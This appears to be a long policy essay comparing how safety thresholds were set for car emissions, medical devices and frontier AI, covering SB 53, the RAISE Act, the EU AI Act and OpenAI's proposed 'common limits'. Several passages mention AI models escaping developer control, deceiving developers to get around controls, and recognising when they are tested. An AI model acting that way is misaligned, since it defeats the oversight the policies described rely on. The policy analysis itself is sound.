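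In 2022, the European Commission proposed that the next standard, Euro 7, cut the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 80 to 60 milligrams per kilometre, the limit already in force for petrol cars. Carmakers objected to the cost, and national governments and the European Parliament kept the limit at 80. The law they adopted in 2024 does, though, add limits on particles from brakes and minimum standards for how long electric car batteries last. New types of car must comply from November 29, 2026, and all other new cars a year later.

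## How were the safety numbers for medical devices settled?

A medical device manufacturer usually sets its own limit on acceptable risk, which a regulator or certifier then reviews, whereas carmakers had to meet emission limits that Congress set in 1970. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, follows this approach of having manufacturers set the limits. AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition, requires manufacturers to write objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels. Most members of the American working group worked for device companies or consultancies, although one co-chair came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

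Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips led the international working group. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, he explains that a company's top managers write a policy for setting the criteria. Staff can then use a chart with likelihood on one side, from "improbable" to "frequent", and severity on the other, from "minor" to "fatal". They mark which combinations are negligible, which need more work and which are unacceptable. The criteria must also take account of laws and technical standards, but where those don't settle the matter, two companies can mark the same combination differently.

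European law once gave manufacturers less freedom to set their own risk thresholds. BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), the British edition of the European version, warned that a manufacturer could not apply its own threshold until it had reduced every risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. The manufacturer also had to weigh all the remaining risks against the device's benefits, even those it considered acceptable. Van Vroonhoven writes that the 2019 standard no longer conflicts with EU law, mainly because newer EU regulations adopted the standard's approach. If so, a standard written largely by industry helped shape the law that manufacturers must follow.

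### What a reviewer can refuse

Like medical device manufacturers, AI developers choose their own limits. But a device reviewer can keep a product off the market, while outside reviewers of AI developers' frameworks can usually only comment.

In the EU, the reviewer is usually a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a member state. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lets makers of most low-risk devices declare their own compliance but requires makers of riskier ones to get a certificate. The notified body can refuse a certificate if it finds that the device or the manufacturer's procedures do not meet the requirements. It can also limit the device to certain patients or require further studies once the device is on sale. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw it if the manufacturer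 stops complying and does not correct the problem in time.

In the US, the FDA reviews medical devices itself, but this compulsory review can be quite light. Companies must show that high-risk devices are safe and effective. Most devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Evidence Models for the Least Burdensome Means to Market* (1999) noted that the vast majority of these devices needed no new clinical data.

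### Twice the average for heart valves

For some devices, the FDA has set its own safety number. The one for artificial heart valves began as a proposal from the manufacturers. In early 1993, the FDA's draft guidance recommended trials that randomly assign patients to a new valve or an established one. The manufacturers' association, HIMA, objected in comments drawn from staff at five valve makers, as the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported. HIMA argued that surgeons have a duty to choose the best valve for each patient. It also estimated that a proper comparison of blood clot rates would take 15,000 patients, more than a third of the number of valves implanted in the US each year. HIMA proposed instead that each new valve be compared with fixed "objective performance criteria" based on published complication rates.

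The FDA adopted this approach in 1994, after a public workshop. It pooled results from 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years (one valve-year is one valve in use for one year). The rate for each main complication, such as clots, bleeding or infection, is the number of cases divided by the valve-years, leaving out cases in the first month after surgery. The FDA required 95% confidence that a new valve's rate was less than twice the pooled average.

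*The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) gives the calculation behind the size of the trial. If the average rate of a complication is 1.2% a year, the limit is 2.4%. In 800 valve-years, an average valve would have about 10 cases and a valve at the limit about 19. The FDA wanted a valve at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, and an average valve to have an 80% chance. Allowing up to 12 cases comes close to this, since a valve at the limit would pass about 6% of the time and an average valve about 83%, which means an average valve would fail about one time in six.

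Grunkemeier, a statistician at Oregon Health & Science University, quotes the original proposal for the factor of two, which described it as one of several "arbitrary criteria". The factor did make trials affordable. By the same calculation, a limit of 1.5 times the average would require about 2,600 valve-years, more than three times as many as a limit of twice the average. The average came from evidence, but how much worse than average a valve was allowed to be was a value judgement, influenced by the cost of trials.

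The criteria have a good record. According to Grunkemeier, only one approved valve has left the market because of complications after surgery. It did not have to meet the criteria because the FDA approved it as a change to an existing valve, and a later analysis found that it would have failed them. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a threshold also needs a rule for when a modified product counts as new. AI developers face the same question of what counts as new whenever they update a model.

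#### When a valve missed the limit

The FDA can approve a device that misses a limit. Its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the Avalus valve, which the agency approved in July 2017, compares the results of an 864-patient trial with the criteria. The valve met the limits for clots, leaks and infection but missed both limits for bleeding.

| Complication | Measured rate a year | Upper confidence bound | Limit |
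|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel in the blood | 1.7% | 2.55% | 5.0% |
| Infection of the heart lining or valve | 1.3% | 2.11% | 2.4% |
| All bleeding | 3.6% | 4.81% | 2.8% |
| Major bleeding | 2.5% | 3.55% | 1.8% |

Even the measured bleeding rates were above the limits, so these were not narrow misses. The FDA approved the valve anyway because every case of bleeding involved drugs that prevent clotting, and the agency found no direct link to the valve. That explanation is plausible, but many patients in the older studies presumably took such drugs too, so the limits should already have allowed for some of this bleeding. Still, the FDA published the limit, the result and its reason for making an exception, so outsiders can judge the decision.

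#### How the standard changed

ISO adopted the FDA's criteria in 2005. The FDA withdrew its own guidance the same year, and in 2010 it proposed to use ISO's table. In 2012 ISO asked a group of manufacturers, doctors, statisticians and FDA staff to update the numbers. The group used newer studies covering more than 200,000 patient-years and lowered all the average rates, which made the limits look stricter.

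But they also relaxed the test by dropping the requirement for 95% confidence. A valve's measured rate now only had to be below twice the average. If the average had stayed at 1.2%, a valve could have passed with 19 cases in 800 valve-years instead of about 12, and a valve whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have passed about half the time. The average would have had to fall by about a third, to 0.8%, to keep the test as strict as before. Comparing two versions of a threshold therefore requires checking how each test treats uncertainty as well as the number itself.

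The method also needs historical data. *Sample Size Requirements for Clinical Trials of Transcatheter Valve Replacement* explains that valves inserted through a blood vessel had no such criteria because researchers did not yet know their average complication rates. It instead recommends that trials follow at least 150 patients for a year and collect at least 400 patient-years of data in total. AI-assisted biological attacks have no known average rate either, so regulators could similarly set a minimum size for uplift trials, even before anyone can agree on what result is acceptable.

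### Accuracy bounds for glucose monitors

The FDA's number for glucose monitors came from its review of a single company's product. In December 2017 Dexcom asked the agency to classify the G6, a sensor worn on the body that measures glucose every few minutes and can send the readings to an insulin pump. New types of device normally need full premarket approval, but in March 2018 the FDA decided that the G6 and similar devices could go in a lower risk class if they met certain conditions. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added those conditions to the federal regulations.

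The company must compare the monitor's readings with laboratory blood tests. A set share of the readings must be close to the laboratory result, and almost none may be far from it.

| Monitor's reading | Share within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Share within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% | Over 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% | Over 99% |

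The bounds are in mg/dL for readings below 70 mg/dL and are percentages for higher readings. Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. Some errors are never acceptable. For example, the monitor must not read above 180 when the blood value is below 70, because a pump could respond by giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

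The manufacturer must have 95% confidence that the true share is above each bound. If readings were independent, a study with 100 readings in the middle range would need about 77% of them within 15% of the blood value, while a study with 10,000 would need about 71%. Uncertainty therefore counts against the manufacturer, which gives it a reason to run a larger study. Anthropic did not require this confidence when it compared the result of its small early uplift trial with its cut-off.

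The classification let Dexcom's rivals use the 510(k) route if they met the same bounds. Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2, for instance, comes under the same regulation, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Innolitics' *Eversense AP CGM System* describes an implanted, steroid-releasing sensor with its own set of conditions.

Still, the first applicant had an advantage, because the FDA wrote the bounds while reviewing that applicant's data. A rival device with a different pattern of errors would have to meet bounds written around the first applicant's device. The order lists the dangers of inaccurate readings but does not explain why the middle bound is 70% rather than, say, 75%.

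### How an average hid errors in pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters show that a safety threshold can be easy to check and still not protect some patients. These devices, usually clipped to a finger, shine light through the skin to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. For years, the FDA accepted most types if their average error was no more than 3 percentage points. Its 2013 guidance called for tests with at least 10 healthy volunteers and 200 readings. At least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, had to have dark skin.

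The "average" was a root-mean-square error. Testers subtract the oxygen level in a blood sample from the device's reading, square each difference, average the squares and take the square root:

error = √(average of (reading − true value)²)

For any group of patients, the square of this error equals the square of the bias (how far the readings are off on average) plus the square of the spread around that bias.

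Suppose a device has no bias for the people who provide 80% of the readings but reads 3 points too high for those who provide the other 20%, with a spread of 2 points in both groups. The mean squared error is 4 in the larger group and 9 + 4 = 13 in the smaller one. The root-mean-square error across all readings is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13), or about 2.4 points, so the device passes. In the smaller group alone, it is √13, or about 3.6 points, and the device would fail.

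If a patient's true oxygen level is 88% and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a falsely reassuring reading of 92% or more is about 2% in the larger group and 31% in the smaller one.

In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a similar pattern in hospital patients. Pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The researchers checked how often a blood sample showed a level below 88% within minutes of an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%. In their own hospital, this happened for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a larger data set from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The researchers used recorded race and did not measure skin colour, so they could not show how much of the gap came from skin pigment.

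The problem was not entirely new, since researchers had published laboratory work on skin colour and oximeter accuracy in 2005. The FDA issued a safety warning in 2021 and consulted outside experts in 2022 and 2024. The 2022 panel wanted it to lower the 3% limit. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft published that January, kept the 3% but proposed a much more demanding test:

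- The study should include at least 150 people and 3,000 pairs of readings, with at least a quarter of the participants in each of three skin-tone groups.
- The company should show with 95% confidence that the overall error is below 3%.
- The average bias of any two groups should differ by less than 1.5 points when the true oxygen level is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

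The example device, with its 3-point difference, would now fail in the upper range. It could still pass in the lower range, but staff would usually respond to readings that low anyway. The increase in people matters more than the increase in readings, because repeated readings from one person tend to share the same bias. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that commenters nevertheless wanted the FDA to justify the larger study and follow a forthcoming ISO standard more closely.

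More than five years after the hospital study, the FDA had not finished fixing a simple flaw in the oximeter test. It still marked the guidance as a draft in April 2026, and the guidance was still at the top of the agency's list of actions on oximeters in June. Even the final version would only be a recommendation. According to MedTech Dive, it would not cover "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

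The average result of an uplift trial can also hide a dangerous group. If a model gives most novices no help but makes a few far more capable, the average uplift may look acceptable even though those few are the people the threshold is meant to detect.

### Who pays the reviewer?

Since 2002, device companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews through a fee on most applications. The fee for a full premarket approval now exceeds half a million dollars, with discounts for small businesses. Every five years the FDA negotiates the fees and its targets for review times with industry associations, and Congress then writes the fees into law. The FDA must also consult patient and consumer groups, but in separate meetings. The current agreement expires in September 2027.

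This gives the industry influence over the agency's budget and pace, but not much direct influence over any single decision. A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its device or rejects it, and it cannot take its application to a competing agency. Industry pressure is more likely to affect how much evidence the FDA asks for. In 1997 Congress had already told the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way for companies to support their applications. When the agency drafted guidance on this two years later, it drew partly on a proposal from an industry task force.

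Notified bodies have a more direct conflict of interest. A manufacturer chooses and pays its own notified body, and can hire a different one next time. This weakness became notorious through Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants by the time French regulators took them off the market in 2010.

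TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always gave notice, and PIP hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV never tested the implants or examined the purchase records that could have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to do either, or to make unannounced visits, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV argued that it was also a victim of the fraud, but a French appeals court found it negligent in 2021.

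A stricter limit on implant risk would not have helped, because PIP was selling a different product from the one TÜV had reviewed. The 2017 regulation therefore gave notified bodies more duties, including making unannounced visits and checking samples of devices. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once and must disclose any earlier refusal, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient reviewer. The European Union also bans notified bodies from advertising themselves as quicker or less strict than their competitors. For the riskiest implants, a notified body that disagrees with a panel of outside experts must fully justify its decision.

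Stricter review has also had drawbacks. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation concluded that the EU's device rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients.

### Approving changes in advance

Reviews take months, and the makers of AI-enabled devices may want to update their software much more often. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Shortly afterwards, it issued what OR Manager (2025) describes as the first comprehensive draft guidance on such devices over their whole life.

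A plan lists the changes the company intends to make, sets out how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the company retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update finds only 88%, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants to use the program on children, which the plan does not mention, it has to apply again.

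The reviewer approves the pass mark before anyone knows the result of the update. This prevents a company from lowering the mark after a disappointing test. AI developers could use similar plans to revise their thresholds. But the company usually runs the tests itself, and a badly chosen pass mark would apply to every later version. If the stroke program's plan checked only the overall detection rate, an update that made the program worse for one group of patients could still pass, as the oximeter in the example did.

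The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would bring such plans to the EU as part of a wider simplification of the device rules. The manufacturer would agree the plan with its notified body and could then make the listed changes without giving notice, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. A certifier chosen and paid by the manufacturer would therefore approve future versions as well as the current one. Manufacturers would also have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, so regulators might take longer to learn that an approved change had gone wrong.

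## Which numbers for frontier AI have governments already fixed?

Governments have so far used numbers in frontier AI law mostly to define which developers must follow the rules and, in three American states, how much harm counts as a catastrophe. No legislature has yet set a requirement for frontier AI comparable to the US Congress's limits on car exhaust or the FDA's accuracy requirements for glucose monitors. Each developer still chooses how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

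| Number | Who chose it | Stated reason | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations (California, New York, Illinois) | State legislatures, reusing a figure from a 2023 federal order | The most advanced models generally take the most computing power to train | The legislatures, with advice from a state agency |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue (same states) | California's legislature, followed by the other two | Better-resourced companies should have heavier duties | The legislatures, with advice from a state agency |
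| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage (same states) | California's legislature, followed by the other two | None for the figures themselves | The legislatures |
| Capability thresholds (same states) | Each developer | Left to the developer | The developer, which must publish its reasons within 30 days |
| More than 10^25 training operations (EU) | The European Parliament and national governments | Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or governments object |
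| Risk tiers (EU Code of Practice) | Each developer | The developer must justify them to the EU's AI Office | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large frontier developers" have to publish a safety framework. These are developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

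The 10^26 figure predates the law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the same figure with a training cost of more than $100 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that AI has advanced mostly through greater use of resources, so the most advanced models are generally those that take the most computing power to train. This supports basing a threshold on the number of operations, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than the EU's 10^25.

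Legislators set the revenue threshold by bargaining. An earlier version of SB 53 put it at $100 million, and they raised it to $500 million in September 2025 to answer opponents' concerns. At the same time, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework.

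California legislators also changed who could revise the numbers. SB 1047 would have created a state board that could update which models the law covered, and an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Under the final version of SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. They could include replacing the compute threshold, which becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, with criteria based on what models can do.

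SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller, specialised ones. SB 53 contains no such ban. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, but does not specify what those thresholds should be.

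#### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

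The committee's analysis explains why the law covers these kinds of incident. Experts whom Newsom commissioned after the veto had recommended concentrating on risks beyond those of earlier technologies, such as search engines. But the analysis gives no calculation behind the 50 people or the $1 billion. SB 1047 had put the damage figure at $500 million.

California's definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at roughly thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A developer that set its capability thresholds to prevent only harm on that scale might overlook attacks that California considers catastrophic.

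The definition also specifies no probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. Legislators have therefore made part of the value judgement about tolerable harm and left the rest to developers.

They defined the baseline more exactly. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot. This guards against "risk creep", in which risk rises gradually because each new model is compared only with those already released.

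#### When a company's threshold becomes law

SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer still decides what to promise, and the risk of a penalty gives it a reason to keep its thresholds vague. It would be hard to prove in court that a developer had ignored a threshold defined by "meaningful" assistance, and much easier if the threshold were a 2.8-fold uplift.

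A developer can also change its thresholds without permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model was approaching a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and justify the change afterwards. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

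*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the general approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also provide evidence for later rules. This is a sensible way to begin when nobody can justify a precise number. But officials can check only whether a company reported accurately and followed its own framework. They have no public limit for judging whether the company tolerates too much risk.

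The law may also produce less evidence than its supporters hope. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but legislators narrowed several categories to cases in which someone is hurt. If an incident like the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls. Regulators learn a lot from near misses and will need records of them to estimate how often an AI system might cause a disaster.

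### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 with different numbers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. As JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains, it also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to reproduce a larger one's abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A company counted as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

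Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December under an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold and dropped the separate rule for distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

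The original act also banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does not. The amendment did make one number stricter, lowering the threshold from 100 people killed or seriously injured in the original definition of critical harm to 51 in the new definition of catastrophic risk. New York seems to have made this change to match California's figure, not because of new evidence about the harm.

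The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer it. The office can make rules to carry out the act and ask for more information, and from 2028 it must report every year with any updates it recommends. Any change to the numbers would still have to come from the legislature.

Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in 2026, along with a virtually identical definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it was also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits starting in 2028. The auditor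 can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever the audit finds.

Under that text, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor could report that the developer had ignored one of its thresholds, but would not have to judge whether the threshold was too high. The developer also chooses the auditor, as a medical device manufacturer chooses its notified body.

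### The EU's 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such figure. Negotiators added it in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had pressed for developers of these models to regulate themselves. The Commission said at the time that models trained with more computing power tend to be more powerful, and that the figure would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The figure identified the leading models of the time and was not based on an estimate of when models become dangerous.

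The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results, the size of the training data, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

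The act requires developers of the models it covers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including serious threats to public health and safety. It doesn't specify a number of deaths, an amount of damage or an acceptable probability.

#### How the Code of Practice works

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act. A signatory works through these steps:

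1. It identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. For each of these four, it writes its own risk tiers. They must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.
3. It explains which safeguards each tier requires and why using the tiers in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
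4. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
5. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, its full framework and a report on the model. The report is normally due by the time of release.

The second and third steps determine the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a developer's next tier for cyberattacks is a model that completes a simulated intrusion into a corporate network in 50% of its attempts. The developer allows a margin of 10 percentage points, so it requires stronger safeguards at 40%. A new model that succeeds in 30% of attempts can go ahead with the existing safeguards. If the developer had set the tier at 35%, the requirement would start at 25%, and the same model would need stronger safeguards. Both tiers are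 measurable and based on capability, so the AI Office would have to decide between them by judging the developer's reasons.

As with medical devices, the company writes the criteria and an outsider reviews them. But the maker of a high-risk device needs a certificate before selling it, while an AI developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has had since then. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared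 with the $1 million penalty in California. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

The European Commission says its first choice of tool is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it had been holding for a year before the new powers began. The talks are private, and the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when this would help to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the AI Office has challenged any developer's tiers, or whether a company has changed one in response.

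The AI Office would find it hard to win a formal challenge on the number alone, because it would have to show that a tier was inappropriate, and neither the act nor the Code contains a limit to compare it with. Its case would be stronger if a developer had left out a safety margin, ignored a test result or failed to give reasons.

### Federal officials decide case by case

The US federal government has intervened more forcefully than these laws would suggest, but without setting a public threshold. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its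 two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If officials have a threshold in mind, developers' customers and the public cannot see it.

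Officials have some good reasons to decide case by case. They may have intelligence about attackers that they cannot publish, and they can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing a threshold. If officials had to wait for a model to cross one of its developer's own thresholds, they could never have acted on the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold.

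But a developer cannot prepare for a limit it does not know about, and safeguards can take a long time to build. Nobody outside the government can check whether it treats similar models alike. Anthropic had to withdraw two models, while OpenAI had to limit the release of one. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, but outsiders have no published standard by which to judge that. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman". That is not evidence that politics influenced the decision in June, but a published threshold would have made it easier to test whether it did.

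Courts also offer less protection than they did in 1973, when judges in the dispute over car exhaust made the EPA defend the formula behind its forecast. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so the Commerce Department may never have to explain its evidence in the same way.

A decision about one product can still lead to a general rule. The FDA set accuracy requirements for one company's glucose monitor, then published them so that competitors could aim for them. The Commerce Department could similarly publish the conditions under which it lets a restricted model return, leaving out any details that would help attackers.

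#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. None of the layers sets a level of capability or risk at which the company must act. As in Illinois, the outside auditor would mostly check a company's controls against limits that the company had chosen.

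Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. That is a fair point about expertise, but the accord relies on outside auditors.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, October 2026) discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. This appears to be the same agreement under another name. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 30) had already used that name for the four-point plan that the same six companies signed.

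The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. For now, it is most likely to lead to a common threshold through the companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices for AI safety.

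## Can developers agree on a shared limit among themselves?

Less than two months after the accord, one of its signatories suggested a way to choose a common threshold. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" for their models, based partly on how well the models predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that text prediction has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both men published data that their companies had kept secret, so outsiders could follow part of a negotiation between close rivals.

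### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding, and the training strengthens behaviour that led to good results. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better.

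Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every other word, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next. If it gave "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is 1.39. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. In practice, models predict "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.

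OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code excluded from their training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the typical probability (geometric mean) that each loss implies.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
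| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to make breakthroughs in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A few percentage points on the scale separate GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics, and the scale doesn't show where an ability will appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points.

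### A limit without a number

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI systems mostly use intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of text. Progress in prediction should therefore show when surprising new abilities are likely, even if AI does much of the development work.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which developers would promise not to cross a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and models to recognise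 more often that they are being tested.

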